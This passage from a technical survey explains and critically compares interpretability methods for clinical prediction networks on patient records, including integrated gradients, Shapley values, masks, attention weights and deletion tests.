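The subtracted term is the product of two biases, which would be there even without any visits. After the last visit, the score for the chosen visits is $w^\top h_T^{\text{rel}}$. This score, the corresponding score for the rest, and the constant add up exactly to the log-odds.

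The score still does not measure the effect of deleting the chosen visits. In the table, deleting them would also remove the mixed products 0.06 and 0.08, so the entry would fall by 0.56 rather than 0.42, even if nothing else changed. The formula also multiplies the relevant part by the whole output gate, which depends on the entire record, although Murdoch and colleagues describe the relevant part as coming "solely" from the chosen words. They tried splitting that gate too and found no improvement.

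The scores of single visits don't generally add up to the log-odds, because products that mix a visit's terms with those of other visits are assigned to the rest. Interactions can therefore be measured by comparing a group's score with the sum of its visits' separate scores. If two neighbouring visits score +0.4 and +0.2 alone but +1.0 as a pair, the interaction is +0.4. Scoring each group takes one pass through the record, and a record with 14 visits has 105 groups of consecutive visits.

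### Predicting asthma in children

*Interpreting patient-Specific risk prediction using contextual decomposition of BiLSTMs* (AlSaad, Malluhi and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to health records three years before PredictPTB. The data covered 11,071 children from a large US database who had respiratory symptoms and more than two visits before the age of five. The task was to predict which of them would have an asthma diagnosis after the age of six, and 6,159 did. The children had about nine visits each, and the inputs were diagnosis codes in order, without dates.

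The LSTM had an AUC of 0.831, an LSTM that reads in both directions had 0.819, and logistic regression had 0.702. To check the decomposition, AlSaad and colleagues added a visit with an invented code to the records and retrained the networks. The added visit always received the highest score when every child who later developed asthma had it and no other child did, but never when it was equally common in both groups.

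They also compared the scores with the coefficients of the logistic regression. The visit with the highest score was the regression's top visit for 60% of the children, and among its top three for 90%. Random choice would give roughly 10% and 30%. This is a strong match, but a perfect match would be a bad sign, because the regression is a much weaker model and the scores would then contain nothing the LSTM had learned beyond it.

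For one child with 19 visits, the last five visits had the highest scores, with codes for pneumonia, respiratory symptoms, asthma and a respiratory infection. For another child with 14 visits, no single visit stood out, but the first four together had the highest score of any group. Those visits included congenital anomalies, an asthma diagnosis before the first birthday and a sleep disorder. Searching for the highest-scoring group tends to select large groups when most visits raise the risk, so the result isn't necessarily the shortest useful summary.

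The LSTM's most common top visit, found in 40% of correctly predicted cases, contained only the code "asthma, unspecified". Nine of the ten most common patterns included an asthma code. AlSaad and colleagues note that the patterns agree with known risk factors. The patterns also show that the model was largely predicting whether asthma already on record would continue, which is easier than predicting new asthma.

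### Integrated gradients

Contextual decomposition needs the LSTM's equations, whereas integrated gradients work for any network whose gradient can be computed. The gradient is the change in output per small change in an input, and it can mislead on its own. *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts* (Hardt, Rajkomar and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a patient with a temperature of 102°F. A slightly different temperature may not change the predicted risk much, even though the fever itself matters.

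The method therefore averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline record $x'$ to the real record $x$. If $F$ is the log-odds, the attribution of input $k$ is

$$A_k=(x_k-x'_k)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_k}\bigl(x'+s\,(x-x')\bigr)\,ds$$

Suppose the log-odds rises by 1.0 between 100°F and 101°F and is flat elsewhere. The gradient at 102°F is zero, but the average gradient between a baseline of 98°F and 102°F is 0.25 per degree, so the attribution is 4 × 0.25 = +1.0.

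The attributions of all inputs add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, the prediction for $x$ minus the prediction for the baseline $x'$. Each attribution also has a sign, positive or negative. *TIMING* (2025), an adaptation of the method to time series, notes that many competing methods give only the size of an effect. Using 50 points on the path takes 50 forward and 50 backward passes, however many inputs there are.

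Integrated gradients split the effect of an interaction between the inputs involved. If atrial fibrillation and apixaban raise the log-odds by 2 only when both are present, each gets +1, yet deleting either one lowers the log-odds by 2. The integration path also passes through records that can't exist, such as one with half a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation. SWING, from *Delta-XAI*, includes the patient's past observations in the path to make the intermediate records more realistic.

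### Shapley values and TimeSHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a shared reward among players. Here the players are visits or variables. The method adds them to a baseline record in every possible order and averages the change that each one makes on joining. Suppose the log-odds is −2.0 with neither of two visits, −1.5 with only the first, −1.0 with only the second and +0.5 with both:

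| | Effect of adding it to the empty record | Effect of deleting it from the full record | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First visit | +0.5 | +1.5 | +1.0 |
| Second visit | +1.0 | +2.0 | +1.5 |

The Shapley values add up to the full difference of 2.5, while the deletion effects add up to 3.5 because each deletion effect includes the interaction. With two players, a Shapley value is the average of the other two columns. With more players, it also averages over all the partly filled records in between.

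*TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) adapted this idea to recurrent networks. It can score events, variables, or single cells (one variable at one event). To remove any of these, it substitutes average values from the training data and reruns the whole sequence. Bento and colleagues tested it on bank fraud, but other researchers have since used it on patient data.

A sequence of $l$ events has $2^l$ possible subsets. The median bank sequence had about 139 events, so TimeSHAP runs the network on a sample of up to 32,000 subsets and fits a weighted linear model to the results. To reduce the number of players (the units that receive Shapley values), it first looks for a block of old events whose joint Shapley value is below a threshold and treats the block as one player. This shortened the median sequence to 14 players and raised the share of sequences short enough for an exact calculation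 from 10% to 58%.

The sampled values remain unstable. Over ten runs on the same sequences, their standard deviation was 1.71 times the mean without the shortening and 0.98 times the mean with it. The shortening can also hide influential old events, because its threshold applies to their combined contribution. An old diagnosis worth +0.3 and an old treatment worth −0.3 would cancel out and disappear into the block.

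Clinical versions differ mainly in what they treat as a player and which prediction they explain. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) applies TimeSHAP to intensive care patients at every time step, using only the data up to that step, so the amount of computation grows with the number of predictions. *DynSurvX* (2026) first assigns one Shapley value to each variable's whole history in a survival model, then divides the history into time intervals to show when the variable mattered.

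### Learned masks and silenced activations

Ho, Aczon and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting a Recurrent Neural Network's Predictions of ICU Mortality Risk*, looked for a set of inputs whose removal makes the predicted risk vanish. Their LSTM predicts death every hour from 398 variables, and they trained and tested it on 9,855 stays in a children's intensive care unit. For each stay, they search for a mask $M$ of ones and zeros that minimises

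$$f(x\odot M)+\lambda\times(\text{number of zeros in }M)$$

where $f$ is the predicted risk. The first term pushes the risk towards zero at every hour, and the second keeps the number of removed inputs small. The mask contains no fractions because half a chest X-ray has no meaning. The search first finds a nearly binary mask by gradient descent, then chooses a cut-off that turns it into ones and zeros.

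A learned mask selects inputs that together account for the risk, but it doesn't measure how much each one contributes, and it leaves out inputs that lower the risk. Ho and colleagues also computed Shapley values for the same network. As Bento and colleagues point out, this calculation varies only the current hour's inputs and keeps the hidden state fixed. If yesterday's low blood pressure causes today's high risk, its effect is included in the baseline rather than attributed to any input.

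The median computing time per patient was 0.95 minutes for the Shapley values and 4.60 minutes for the mask, compared with 0.002 minutes for the predictions.

Azzalini, Dolci and Vagaggini (2023), in *An Interpretable Deep-Learning Framework for Predicting Hospital Readmissions from Electronic Health Records*, remove activations inside the network instead of inputs. Their model combines an LSTM with filters that scan the codes, and keeps only each filter's strongest response. To score a code, they set to zero every filter whose strongest response came from that code and measure how far the predicted probability falls. For example, a code scores 30 points if the probability falls from 90% to 60%.

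The method doesn't reproduce the effect of deleting a code from the record. If a filter's strongest response is 0.9 and its second strongest is 0.8, deleting the code could leave the filter at 0.8, but the method sets it to zero. Azzalini and colleagues chose this method after a standard one, based on changing the inputs, gave unsatisfactory results because their time-structured inputs were hard to change sensibly.

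### What counts as absent

Integrated gradients, Shapley values and masks all compare the record with a version in which something is missing. Zero is a common choice for the missing value, but its meaning depends on the format of the data:

| Input | Meaning of zero |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis code | nobody recorded the diagnosis |
| Drug dose | the patient didn't receive the drug |
| Creatinine in micromoles per litre | an impossible result |
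| Creatinine rescaled around the average | an average result, or no test if the model fills gaps with the average |
| Change in creatinine since the last hour | the same result, or no new test |

The choice of baseline can reverse the sign of an attribution. Suppose the log-odds rises by 0.02 for each micromole of creatinine, and the invented patient's latest result is 131. Creatinine contributes +0.86 relative to the check-up result of 88 and +0.44 relative to the first hospital result of 109. If the baseline is the average in the intensive care unit, say 140 because most patients there are very ill, the contribution is −0.18. All three figures are correct, but a doctor who sees "creatinine, −0.18" might think the result is healthy.

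When a model receives both a test result and a marker for whether the test took place, the baseline has to specify both. Setting only the rescaled result to zero represents a test with an average result, while setting the marker to zero as well represents no test.

Ho and colleagues tried to remove the ambiguity by feeding their network hour-to-hour changes, so that zero always means "no change". But the changes accumulate, so deleting one shifts every later value. If a heart rate goes from 100 to 120 and back to 100, the changes are +20 and −20. Deleting the first change leaves a record of 100, 100 and 80, although the final measurement was 100.

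Average values can also create unlikely patients, such as one with a very low hemoglobin and an average hematocrit. *DynSHAP* (2026) instead predicts the missing values from those that remain, which produces more realistic histories. However, an input can then get credit that belongs to another. If a model uses only hemoglobin, hematocrit still gets a score because it helps to predict hemoglobin.

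Finding a usable baseline for integrated gradients is no easier for text. Murdoch and colleagues had to experiment at length before they settled on a sequence of full stops.

### Why the risk rose

A doctor returning to a patient after several hours may want to know what has changed rather than why the risk is high. Many intensive care patients are always at high risk, so repeated alerts about the same danger are of little use. Hardt and colleagues studied alerts for patients whose predicted risk of death had risen by at least half since the morning round and was now at least 20%.

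Their main method is integrated gradients with a special baseline. Everything up to the doctor's last look stays as it was. After that, the baseline keeps the times of all the measurements but replaces each result with the last one the doctor could have seen:

| | Noon | 1 pm | 2 pm | 3 pm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, °F | 99 | 100.1 | 100.2 | 100.9 |
| Baseline for a last look at 1:30 pm | 99 | 100.1 | 100.1 | 100.1 |

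Because both records contain the same tests at the same times, the attributions measure the effect of the new results and not of the decision to order them, so they don't have to add up to the rise in risk. Suppose the risk was 20% at the last prediction and is 35% now, but the network would give 26% if all the new results had been unchanged. The attributions then add up to 9 percentage points. The other 6 points of the 15-point rise come from the new tests having been done and from the passage of time.

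The scores from another of their methods do add up to the rise in risk. The network reads one result per step, and the method credits each result with the change in risk at that step, $p_t-p_{t-1}$. If the risk goes from 20% to 26%, 24% and then 35%, the three results get +6, −2 and +11 points, which add up to the 15-point rise. The changes are noisy, so Hardt and colleagues retrained the network with a penalty on jumps in the risk. This method also gives all the credit for an interaction to whichever result arrives last.

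They left drugs out of the explanations because a drug such as norepinephrine is associated with a high risk of death even though it reduces that risk. Results can have the same problem. A tidal volume (the air moved in one breath) of 500 ml is normal, but it was associated with a high risk because doctors more often set a fixed volume, commonly 500 ml, for the sicker patients on ventilators. An attribution to that value could be faithful to the model without giving the doctor any information about the patient's lungs.

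The raters, an intensive care doctor and two medical students, judged 57% of the top results from integrated gradients to be signs of deterioration, compared with 24% of random picks. However, Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations may not be faithful to the alerts, because a separate model produced the alerts.

*DeltaSHAP* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley values for the same purpose. It divides the change between two consecutive predictions among the newly observed variables, giving each a positive or negative share. To run fast enough for live monitoring, it samples the orders in which the variables are added.

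### Directions for medical concepts

All these methods score recorded inputs, but doctors also think in concepts such as "infection", which involve many inputs. Mincu, Baur and colleagues (2020), in *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records*, looked for such concepts in the hidden state of a recurrent network. Their network predicts kidney injury within 48 hours from 70,770 inputs in MIMIC-III, with an AUC of 0.798.

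For each concept, they collect stays that show it and control stays that don't. They then train a linear classifier to tell the hidden states of the two groups apart. The classifier's weights, rescaled to length one, give the concept's direction $v$. Two numbers describe its role at time $t$:

$$\text{presence}=\frac{(h_t-h_{t-24})^\top v}{\lVert h_t-h_{t-24}\rVert},\qquad \text{influence}=\left(\frac{\partial p}{\partial h_t}\right)^{\!\top} v$$

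Presence measures whether the hidden state has moved in the concept's direction, $v$, over the last 24 hours. Influence measures whether a small further move in that direction would raise the predicted risk. If $v$ is (0.6, 0.8) and the state has moved by (3, 4), presence is 1, its maximum. If the gradient of the predicted risk is (0.4, −0.3), influence is 0.24 − 0.24 = 0, so the concept is fully present but has no local effect on the prediction.

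This method compares against control stays, so choosing the controls replaces choosing a baseline. It takes little computation, but someone with medical knowledge has to define each concept. Mincu and colleagues matched the groups on age, sex, length of stay and other features, but a difference they didn't match on could still produce a direction that represents something other than the concept it is named after.

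The concept of kidney injury itself, included as a check, had a positive influence throughout. Painkillers that can harm the kidneys had only a small and unclear influence. Antibiotics, used as a proxy for infection, had a positive influence, and the classifiers for them were right 61% to 65% of the time.

The classifiers for sex, which was not among the network's inputs, did no better than chance. Mincu and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove the network ignores sex, because the examples may have been too varied or the time window wrong. They also warn of the opposite error, in which a researcher keeps adjusting the definition of a concept until it appears.

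## Tests of whether the highlighted inputs drive the prediction

Integrated gradients, Shapley values and learned masks can rank the inputs of the same record differently, and a doctor can't tell from the rankings which one shows the inputs that drove the prediction. Researchers test such rankings by using artificial data for which they know the right answer, by changing a network's attention weights, or by deleting the highlighted inputs from real records and running the network again.

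### Artificial data with a known answer

The best-known artificial dataset switches between two hidden states. Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues used it in 2020 to test their method FIT (feature importance in time), and Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, made the test harder. Each of 1,000 series has 200 steps and three inputs, whose distribution depends on the current state $s_t$. Every step also has a yes-or-no label with probability

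$$p_t=\begin{cases}\sigma(x_{2,t}) & \text{if } s_t=0\\ \sigma(x_{3,t}) & \text{if } s_t=1\end{cases}$$

The label depends on the second input in one state and on the third in the other, but never directly on the first. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a GRU on 800 of the series, then checked whether each method identified the one-third of the input values that directly affect the label.

FIT scores each new measurement by how much of the shift in the prediction it accounts for at that time step. Suppose the predicted risk rises from 20% to 35% when a new set of measurements arrives. If the new heart rate alone would have raised it to 33%, the heart rate accounts for most of the shift and gets a high score.

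Dynamask, the method that Crabbé and van der Schaar proposed, learns a number $m$ between 0 and 1 for every input at every step. In one version, it blends each value with the average $\mu$ of the same variable at neighbouring steps:

$$\tilde x_{t,i}=m_{t,i}\,x_{t,i}+(1-m_{t,i})\,\mu_{t,i}$$

If the heart rate is 140 and the average around it is 100, then $m=1$ leaves it at 140, $m=0.5$ gives 120 and $m=0$ gives 100. The search looks for a mask that changes the predictions as little as possible while keeping only a chosen fraction of the inputs. A further penalty, $\sum|m_{t+1,i}-m_{t,i}|$, can discourage jumps in the mask over time. Repeating the search with different fractions finds the smallest one that preserves the predictions to within a set tolerance. Ho and colleagues instead used a mask to look for a small set of inputs whose removal makes the risk vanish.

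Precision is the share of highlighted inputs that are in the answer key, and recall is the share of the key that the method highlights. Both are averages over many cut-offs here:

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamask | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Occlusion (replace an input, rerun the network) | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| FIT | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| RETAIN | 0.42 | 0.51 |

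A third of the inputs were important, so random highlighting would have a precision of 0.33. With a cut-off of 0.5, integrated gradients marked 87% of the inputs as important and Dynamask marked 32%. The two methods differ much less when only the order of the scores counts, with an AUC of 0.93 for Dynamask and 0.91 for integrated gradients.

The test's design may partly explain the poor results of FIT and RETAIN. FIT measures shifts, which suited the original experiment's focus on the moments when the state switches, but this experiment counts every step. RETAIN's scores must come from a RETAIN network, so they can't explain the GRU that the other methods explained. Crabbé and van der Schaar also describe these scores as attention weights, which are different from RETAIN's contributions.

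The answer key lists the inputs that generated the labels, but the GRU never receives the state and has to infer it. All three inputs and their earlier values carry information about the state. A GRU that has learned the task well should therefore use inputs that the key counts as irrelevant, and a faithful method would lose precision for highlighting them.

In another test, Crabbé and van der Schaar avoided this difficulty by replacing the network with a known formula, a sum of squares over a few chosen inputs out of 50 variables at 50 steps. They followed a 2020 benchmark by Ismail and colleagues, which had found that standard methods perform poorly when only a few variables or a few steps matter. Every method had a precision of at least 0.99. Dynamask's recall was 0.58 with few relevant variables and 0.68 with few relevant steps, while the other methods' recall was between 0.14 and 0.16.

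The other methods could get those low figures even if their scores were right. If two relevant inputs are 3 and 0.5, their squares add 9 and 0.25 to the output, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero would give them exactly those scores. The second score falls below most cut-offs, which lowers the recall. Dynamask pushes its scores towards 0 or 1, so it does well on this measure, but it doesn't show that one input added 36 times as much as the other.

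### Why early inputs fade

In another test, the important inputs come early in the series. Ismail and colleagues reported in 2019 that gradient-based scores for recurrent networks fade for early time steps, so the methods mainly detect important inputs near the end.

The LSTM's forget gates may explain why. In a record with 48 hourly steps, the forget gates at the 47 later steps each multiply what the first hour added to the cell state. If every gate is 0.9, $0.9^{47}$, or 0.7%, of that addition is left, compared with 62% if every gate is 0.99. Information can also travel through the hidden state and the gates, but the direct path through the cell state accounts for much of an LSTM's long memory.

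Ismail and colleagues proposed changing the network instead of the attribution method. In their design, each step attends directly to the current and earlier inputs, which gives early inputs a shorter path to the output.

A low score for an early input can be correct, however. If the LSTM has retained no information from the first hour, a faithful explanation should give that hour a score near zero, even when the designer of the data put the answer there. Deleting the first hour and running the network again would help show whether the low score is correct. The network probably did not use that hour if the prediction stays the same, but a large change means the attribution method missed the hour's influence.

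### The argument over attention weights

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) disputed that attention weights explain a prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. Both papers studied LSTMs with attention that classify texts, including hospital discharge summaries from MIMIC-III.

Jain and Wallace first compared the attention weights with gradients and with the effect of leaving out each word. The attention weights agreed poorly with both measures, although the two measures agreed well with each other. They then kept a trained network's hidden states fixed and replaced its attention weights. The prediction often stayed nearly the same, whether they shuffled the weights or chose new ones as different as possible from the originals. They argued that the original weights can't be a faithful explanation if the network would have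 predicted the same while attending to other words.

Such weights can exist because different weights can give the same average. Suppose three hidden states have scores of 2, 0 and 1, and the log-odds is their weighted average. Weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give a log-odds of 1, and so do weights of 0, 0 and 1. Keeping a yes-or-no prediction the same requires matching only this one number, while the average discharge summary in the diabetes task has 1,858 words, each with its own weight to adjust.

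Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the comparison with gradients but rejected the argument based on replacing the weights. A trained network computes its weights from the text, using parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace instead found new weights for each text separately, so they hadn't shown that any network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a prediction can have several valid explanations, so finding another one doesn't refute the first.

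They therefore trained complete networks to make the same predictions as the original with different attention weights. Such networks existed, but their weights differed less from the originals than those that Jain and Wallace had found. To see whether the weights contained useful information, they gave them to a simpler model that reads each word without its neighbours. These are its F1 scores, which balance missed cases against false alarms:

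| Weights used by the simple model | Diabetes | Anemia |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| From the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| From the LSTM trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 |

On the diabetes task the original weights were clearly better than the alternative ones, which is good evidence that they weren't arbitrary. On the anemia task the two sets were equally useful. The test can't show which words the LSTM relied on. The simple model shows that the highlighted words predict the diagnosis, but the LSTM could have got the same information from other words, since each hidden state mixes a word with its context.

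Jain and Wallace showed that a large attention weight on a word doesn't mean that the network needed to attend to it. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that freely chosen weights are a poor substitute for the weights a network would compute. Neither experiment measures how the prediction changes when an event is missing from a patient's record, because a missing event changes the hidden states as well as the weights.

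### Attention over clinical notes

Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, repeated the tests on notes from MIMIC-III and from patients who had hip or knee surgery in Boston. Attention clearly improved the LSTM's predictions:

| Task | LSTM, AUC | LSTM with attention, AUC | Logistic regression on word counts, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
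| Readmission | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Death within a year | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Knee surgery complications | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Hip surgery complications | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 25 diagnoses | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The weights were less useful as explanations. Their rank correlation with the gradients was between 0.24 and 0.49, so the two rankings agreed on the order of roughly 62% to 75% of word pairs. In most cases, Jain and colleagues could also change the weights without changing the prediction.

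They also replaced the LSTM's attention weights with weights derived from the logistic regression's coefficients, without retraining the network. The AUC for readmission fell only from 0.71 to 0.69, and the AUC for knee surgery rose from 0.79 to 0.81. The LSTM had learned to attend to different words, but its performance didn't depend much on attending to them.

A simpler network in the same study helps to explain the weak correlations. It processed each word separately before applying attention, and its attention weights correlated with the gradients at 0.55 to 0.89. Attention weights seem to reflect each input's influence much better when they apply to inputs that haven't been combined with one another, as in RETAIN.

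Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, gave a similar diagnosis. An LSTM has no reason to preserve a word that its task doesn't need, so the hidden state at that position may contain little of the word. They proposed several ways to keep the two together, such as adding the word's vector to the hidden state or penalising the distance between them during training:

$$\frac{\delta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_t-e_t\rVert^2$$

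Here $e_t$ is the word's vector, $h_t$ is the hidden state, and $\delta$ is the strength of the penalty. They concluded that such changes make attention more credible as an explanation.

Their definition of faithfulness is questionable, though. Under it, attention counts as faithful if most of the weight falls on words a human reader considers relevant to the task. If a network predicts diabetes from the name of a clinic, a faithful explanation should highlight the clinic, but that explanation would be unfaithful under this definition.

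Newer models also apply attention to separate inputs. In *CVTA*, Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026) forecast irregular measurements with attention over each variable's latest value, the age of that value and the variable's recent slope. They report that tests in which they erased attention support the model's explanations.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Deletion tests on real records need no answer key. The researcher ranks a record's inputs by importance, takes the top fraction $q$, and runs the network again both without these inputs and with only these inputs. If $f$ is the predicted probability, then

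$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{comprehensiveness}&=f(\text{whole record})-f(\text{record without the top } q)\\
\text{sufficiency}&=f(\text{whole record})-f(\text{only the top } q)
\end{aligned}
$$

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because removing the important inputs should lower the prediction, and low sufficiency, because those inputs alone should be enough to keep it high.

The first section's example shows how this works. In that model the check-up had the largest attention weight and the hospital stay the largest contribution, and the predicted risk was 40%. Take the top visit in each ranking:

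| Ranking | Top visit | Risk without it | Comprehensiveness | Risk with only it | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By attention weight | Check-up | 69% | −0.29 | 17% | +0.23 |
| By contribution | Hospital stay | 19% | +0.21 | 88% | −0.48 |

The contributions score better on both measures. But the hospital stay on its own gives a risk of 88%, more than twice the original, so it isn't "sufficient" in the ordinary sense. If a lower score counts as better, this overshoot improves the score. Comparing absolute differences would avoid the problem.

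These tests measure whether a ranking of the inputs predicts how much deleting them changes the model's output. RETAIN's contributions can therefore score badly on these tests and still add up exactly to the log-odds.

Redundant inputs can also lower a score. If a network can use either hemoglobin or hematocrit, deleting one may not change the prediction, even if the network was using it. Deleting a group of inputs together reduces this problem if the method ranked both measurements highly.

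### Six methods on MIMIC-IV

In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (March 2026), Fan, Wu and colleagues published a large deletion test that includes a recurrent network. They predicted death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood) from diagnosis codes and laboratory results in MIMIC-IV. For each task they trained StageNet, StageNet with an added attention layer, and a transformer, giving nine pairs of model and task.

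They compared six methods. Three of them haven't come up yet:

- LIME changes a record at random many times and fits a linear model to the network's outputs.
- DeepLIFT passes the difference from a baseline record back through the network, layer by layer.
- GIM adjusts gradients for the way attention weights compensate for each other.

The others were integrated gradients, SHAP (an approximation of Shapley values) and gradient-weighted attention, which multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. This last method works only on the six pairs whose model has attention. Fan and colleagues scored each method by comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency) and counted wins:

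| Method | Beat random highlighting | Beat integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 9 of 9 | |
| SHAP | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

The evidence that integrated gradients beat the older methods is fairly strong. The evidence that gradient-weighted attention beats integrated gradients is weak, because if the two were equally good, gradient-weighted attention would still win at least four of the six pairs about a third of the time. Half of the pairs also involve the transformer, which was only 24% accurate on length of stay, compared with 58% to 59% for the other two models.

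Speed is a better argument for gradient-weighted attention. Fan and colleagues estimate that explaining the predictions for all 137,778 patients in the death task would take 300 hours with SHAP and 64 hours with LIME. Integrated gradients were 36% faster than LIME, and gradient-weighted attention was about 15 times faster than integrated gradients, so it would take roughly three hours. They call SHAP and LIME infeasible, and scored all the methods on only about 1,000 records per task to limit the computing time. But SHAP would take only about eight seconds per patient, so the objection applies to studies of whole populations rather than to a doctor with one patient.

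In Fan and colleagues' experiments, adding attention to StageNet slightly lowered its AUC, from 0.958 to 0.944 for death and from 0.860 to 0.845 for ketoacidosis. The F1 score for ketoacidosis also fell, from 0.17 to 0.06. On length of stay, the two versions were about equal. Fan and colleagues nonetheless suggest adding attention layers to recurrent models, on the grounds that this doesn't harm the predictions.

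### Why two studies of 2026 seem to disagree

*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, November 2026) reports results that look much worse for attention. For one network that predicts readmission in MIMIC-III, attention weights did hardly better than random highlighting, with comprehensiveness of 0.008 and 0.006 respectively. Integrated gradients scored 0.057 and Dynamask 0.085.

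The most important difference is that Yeo and colleagues tested raw attention weights, while Fan and colleagues tested weights multiplied by gradients. In the example with three visits, the log-odds is a constant plus $\sum_j\alpha_j s_j$. Its gradient with respect to the weight $\alpha_j$ is the visit's score $s_j$, so gradient-weighted attention gives $\alpha_j s_j$, which is exactly the visit's contribution. Raw attention leaves out $s_j$ and ranks the check-up first. In a deep network, gradient-weighted attention no longer exactly equals the contribution, but the gradient still indicates how the output would respond to a small change in the weight.

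The models differ too. Yeo and colleagues used four transformers and HyMaTE, the hybrid of Mamba and transformer layers, none of which is purely recurrent. The figure of 0.008 comes from STraTS, a transformer that repeatedly averages its states with their earlier values. Yeo and colleagues found that this averaging makes the states increasingly alike, which may hurt attention weights as well as their own method. On a plainer transformer that predicts death in MIMIC-III, raw attention scored 0.100 and integrated gradients 0.086.

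Averaged over all tasks and both databases, raw attention scored 0.016 to 0.053 on the four networks with usable weights, and random highlighting scored 0.002 to 0.007 on the five networks. The poor result on readmission is therefore not typical, but it shows that raw attention can fail on some networks.

Raw attention can also do well on one measure and badly on the other. For a pretrained transformer that predicts death in MIMIC-III, raw attention had a comprehensiveness of 0.036, compared with 0.003 for random highlighting. But keeping only the 10% of events with the highest attention lowered the prediction by 0.250, while keeping a random 10% lowered it by 0.051. A random sample may better preserve the balance between events that raise the risk and events that lower it.

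The method that Yeo and colleagues proposed had the highest comprehensiveness on four of the five networks, with scores between 0.043 and 0.097. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first network's internal states as combinations of a few learned patterns, such as rising creatinine with falling urine output. A selector then picks the patterns that matter for each patient. Training rewards the selector when the patterns it picks preserve the prediction and when removing them changes it. This objective resembles the final test, which gave the method an advantage over attention and integrated gradients.

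The test also included a remedy that Ismail and colleagues proposed in their 2020 benchmark. The remedy scores the time steps first and then the variables within each step. It slightly improved on integrated gradients on all five networks, by 0.003 to 0.013.

### Records that no patient has

The main objection to deletion tests is that they create records unlike any in the training data. For example, deleting all the creatinine results of an intensive care patient on dialysis produces an unlikely record. If the network's prediction then falls, the creatinine results may have been important, or the network may be responding unpredictably to an unusual record.

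Deleting randomly chosen events helps check whether predictions change simply because the altered records are strange. Random deletions also produce strange records, and their small effects suggest that strangeness alone doesn't move the predictions much. But the check is incomplete, because deleting every creatinine result makes a record stranger than deleting a scattering of unrelated events does.

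Yeo and colleagues made the problem measurable by running the test in three ways. They deleted the events, replaced each value with the variable's median in the training data, or replaced it with the same patient's nearest other value in time. These are the average comprehensiveness scores for two of the networks:

| Method | HyMaTE: deleted | HyMaTE: median | HyMaTE: nearest value | STraTS: deleted | STraTS: median | STraTS: nearest value |
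|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.143 | 0.082 | 0.051 | 0.038 | 0.019 | 0.016 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.066 | 0.098 | 0.049 | 0.095 | 0.106 | 0.067 |
| Dynamask | 0.098 | 0.041 | 0.012 | 0.252 | 0.076 | 0.034 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.033 | 0.063 | 0.012 | 0.036 | 0.087 | 0.029 |
| Random | 0.004 | 0.023 | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.025 | 0.007 |

Whether a test removes events or replaces them with the median matters as much as the choice of attribution method. On HyMaTE, raw attention scores more than twice as high as integrated gradients when events are removed, but lower when they are replaced with the median. On STraTS, the same switch moves Dynamask from a clear first place to third.

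Part of the reason is that deleting a creatinine event also removes the fact that someone ordered the test, while replacing its value doesn't. Yeo and colleagues computed integrated gradients relative to each variable's median, after finding that this baseline gave the best scores. As expected with this baseline, the method does best when the test also replaces values with the median.

Replacing a result with the nearest value in time is preferred because it produces the most realistic records, but this test mainly detects sudden changes. If a patient's creatinine is 300 all day, replacing one result with its neighbour changes nothing, so the test rates a severe and lasting abnormality as unimportant.

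The earlier MIMIC-III test of Crabbé and van der Schaar has a similar limit. They explained a GRU that predicts death from 48 hours of 31 variables, and replaced the values ranked most important with the patient's own average for that variable. Replacing the values Dynamask selected changed the predictions most, although few predictions switched between survival and death. But if a patient's blood pressure was low for the whole 48 hours, the replacement values are also low. Dynamask also learns its masks by blending values with local averages, so the method and the test again remove values in similar ways.

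Another test switches off parts of the network instead of changing the record. Yeo and colleagues switched off the learned patterns that their selector ranked highest. Switching off the top 26 changed the predicted probability by 0.170 on average, compared with 0.099 when the same number of selected patterns were switched off in random order. However, this test may put the network in internal states that it has never produced for a real patient.

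An explanation can pass a deletion test and still not look sensible to a doctor. Yeo and colleagues also checked whether each method highlighted values that count as severe under SOFA, a standard score of organ failure. On STraTS, WinIT matched SOFA best, with an AUC of 0.62. WinIT removes a variable over a stretch of time. But its comprehensiveness in the nearest-value test was 0.032, less than half that of integrated gradients.

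### When the prediction changes every five minutes

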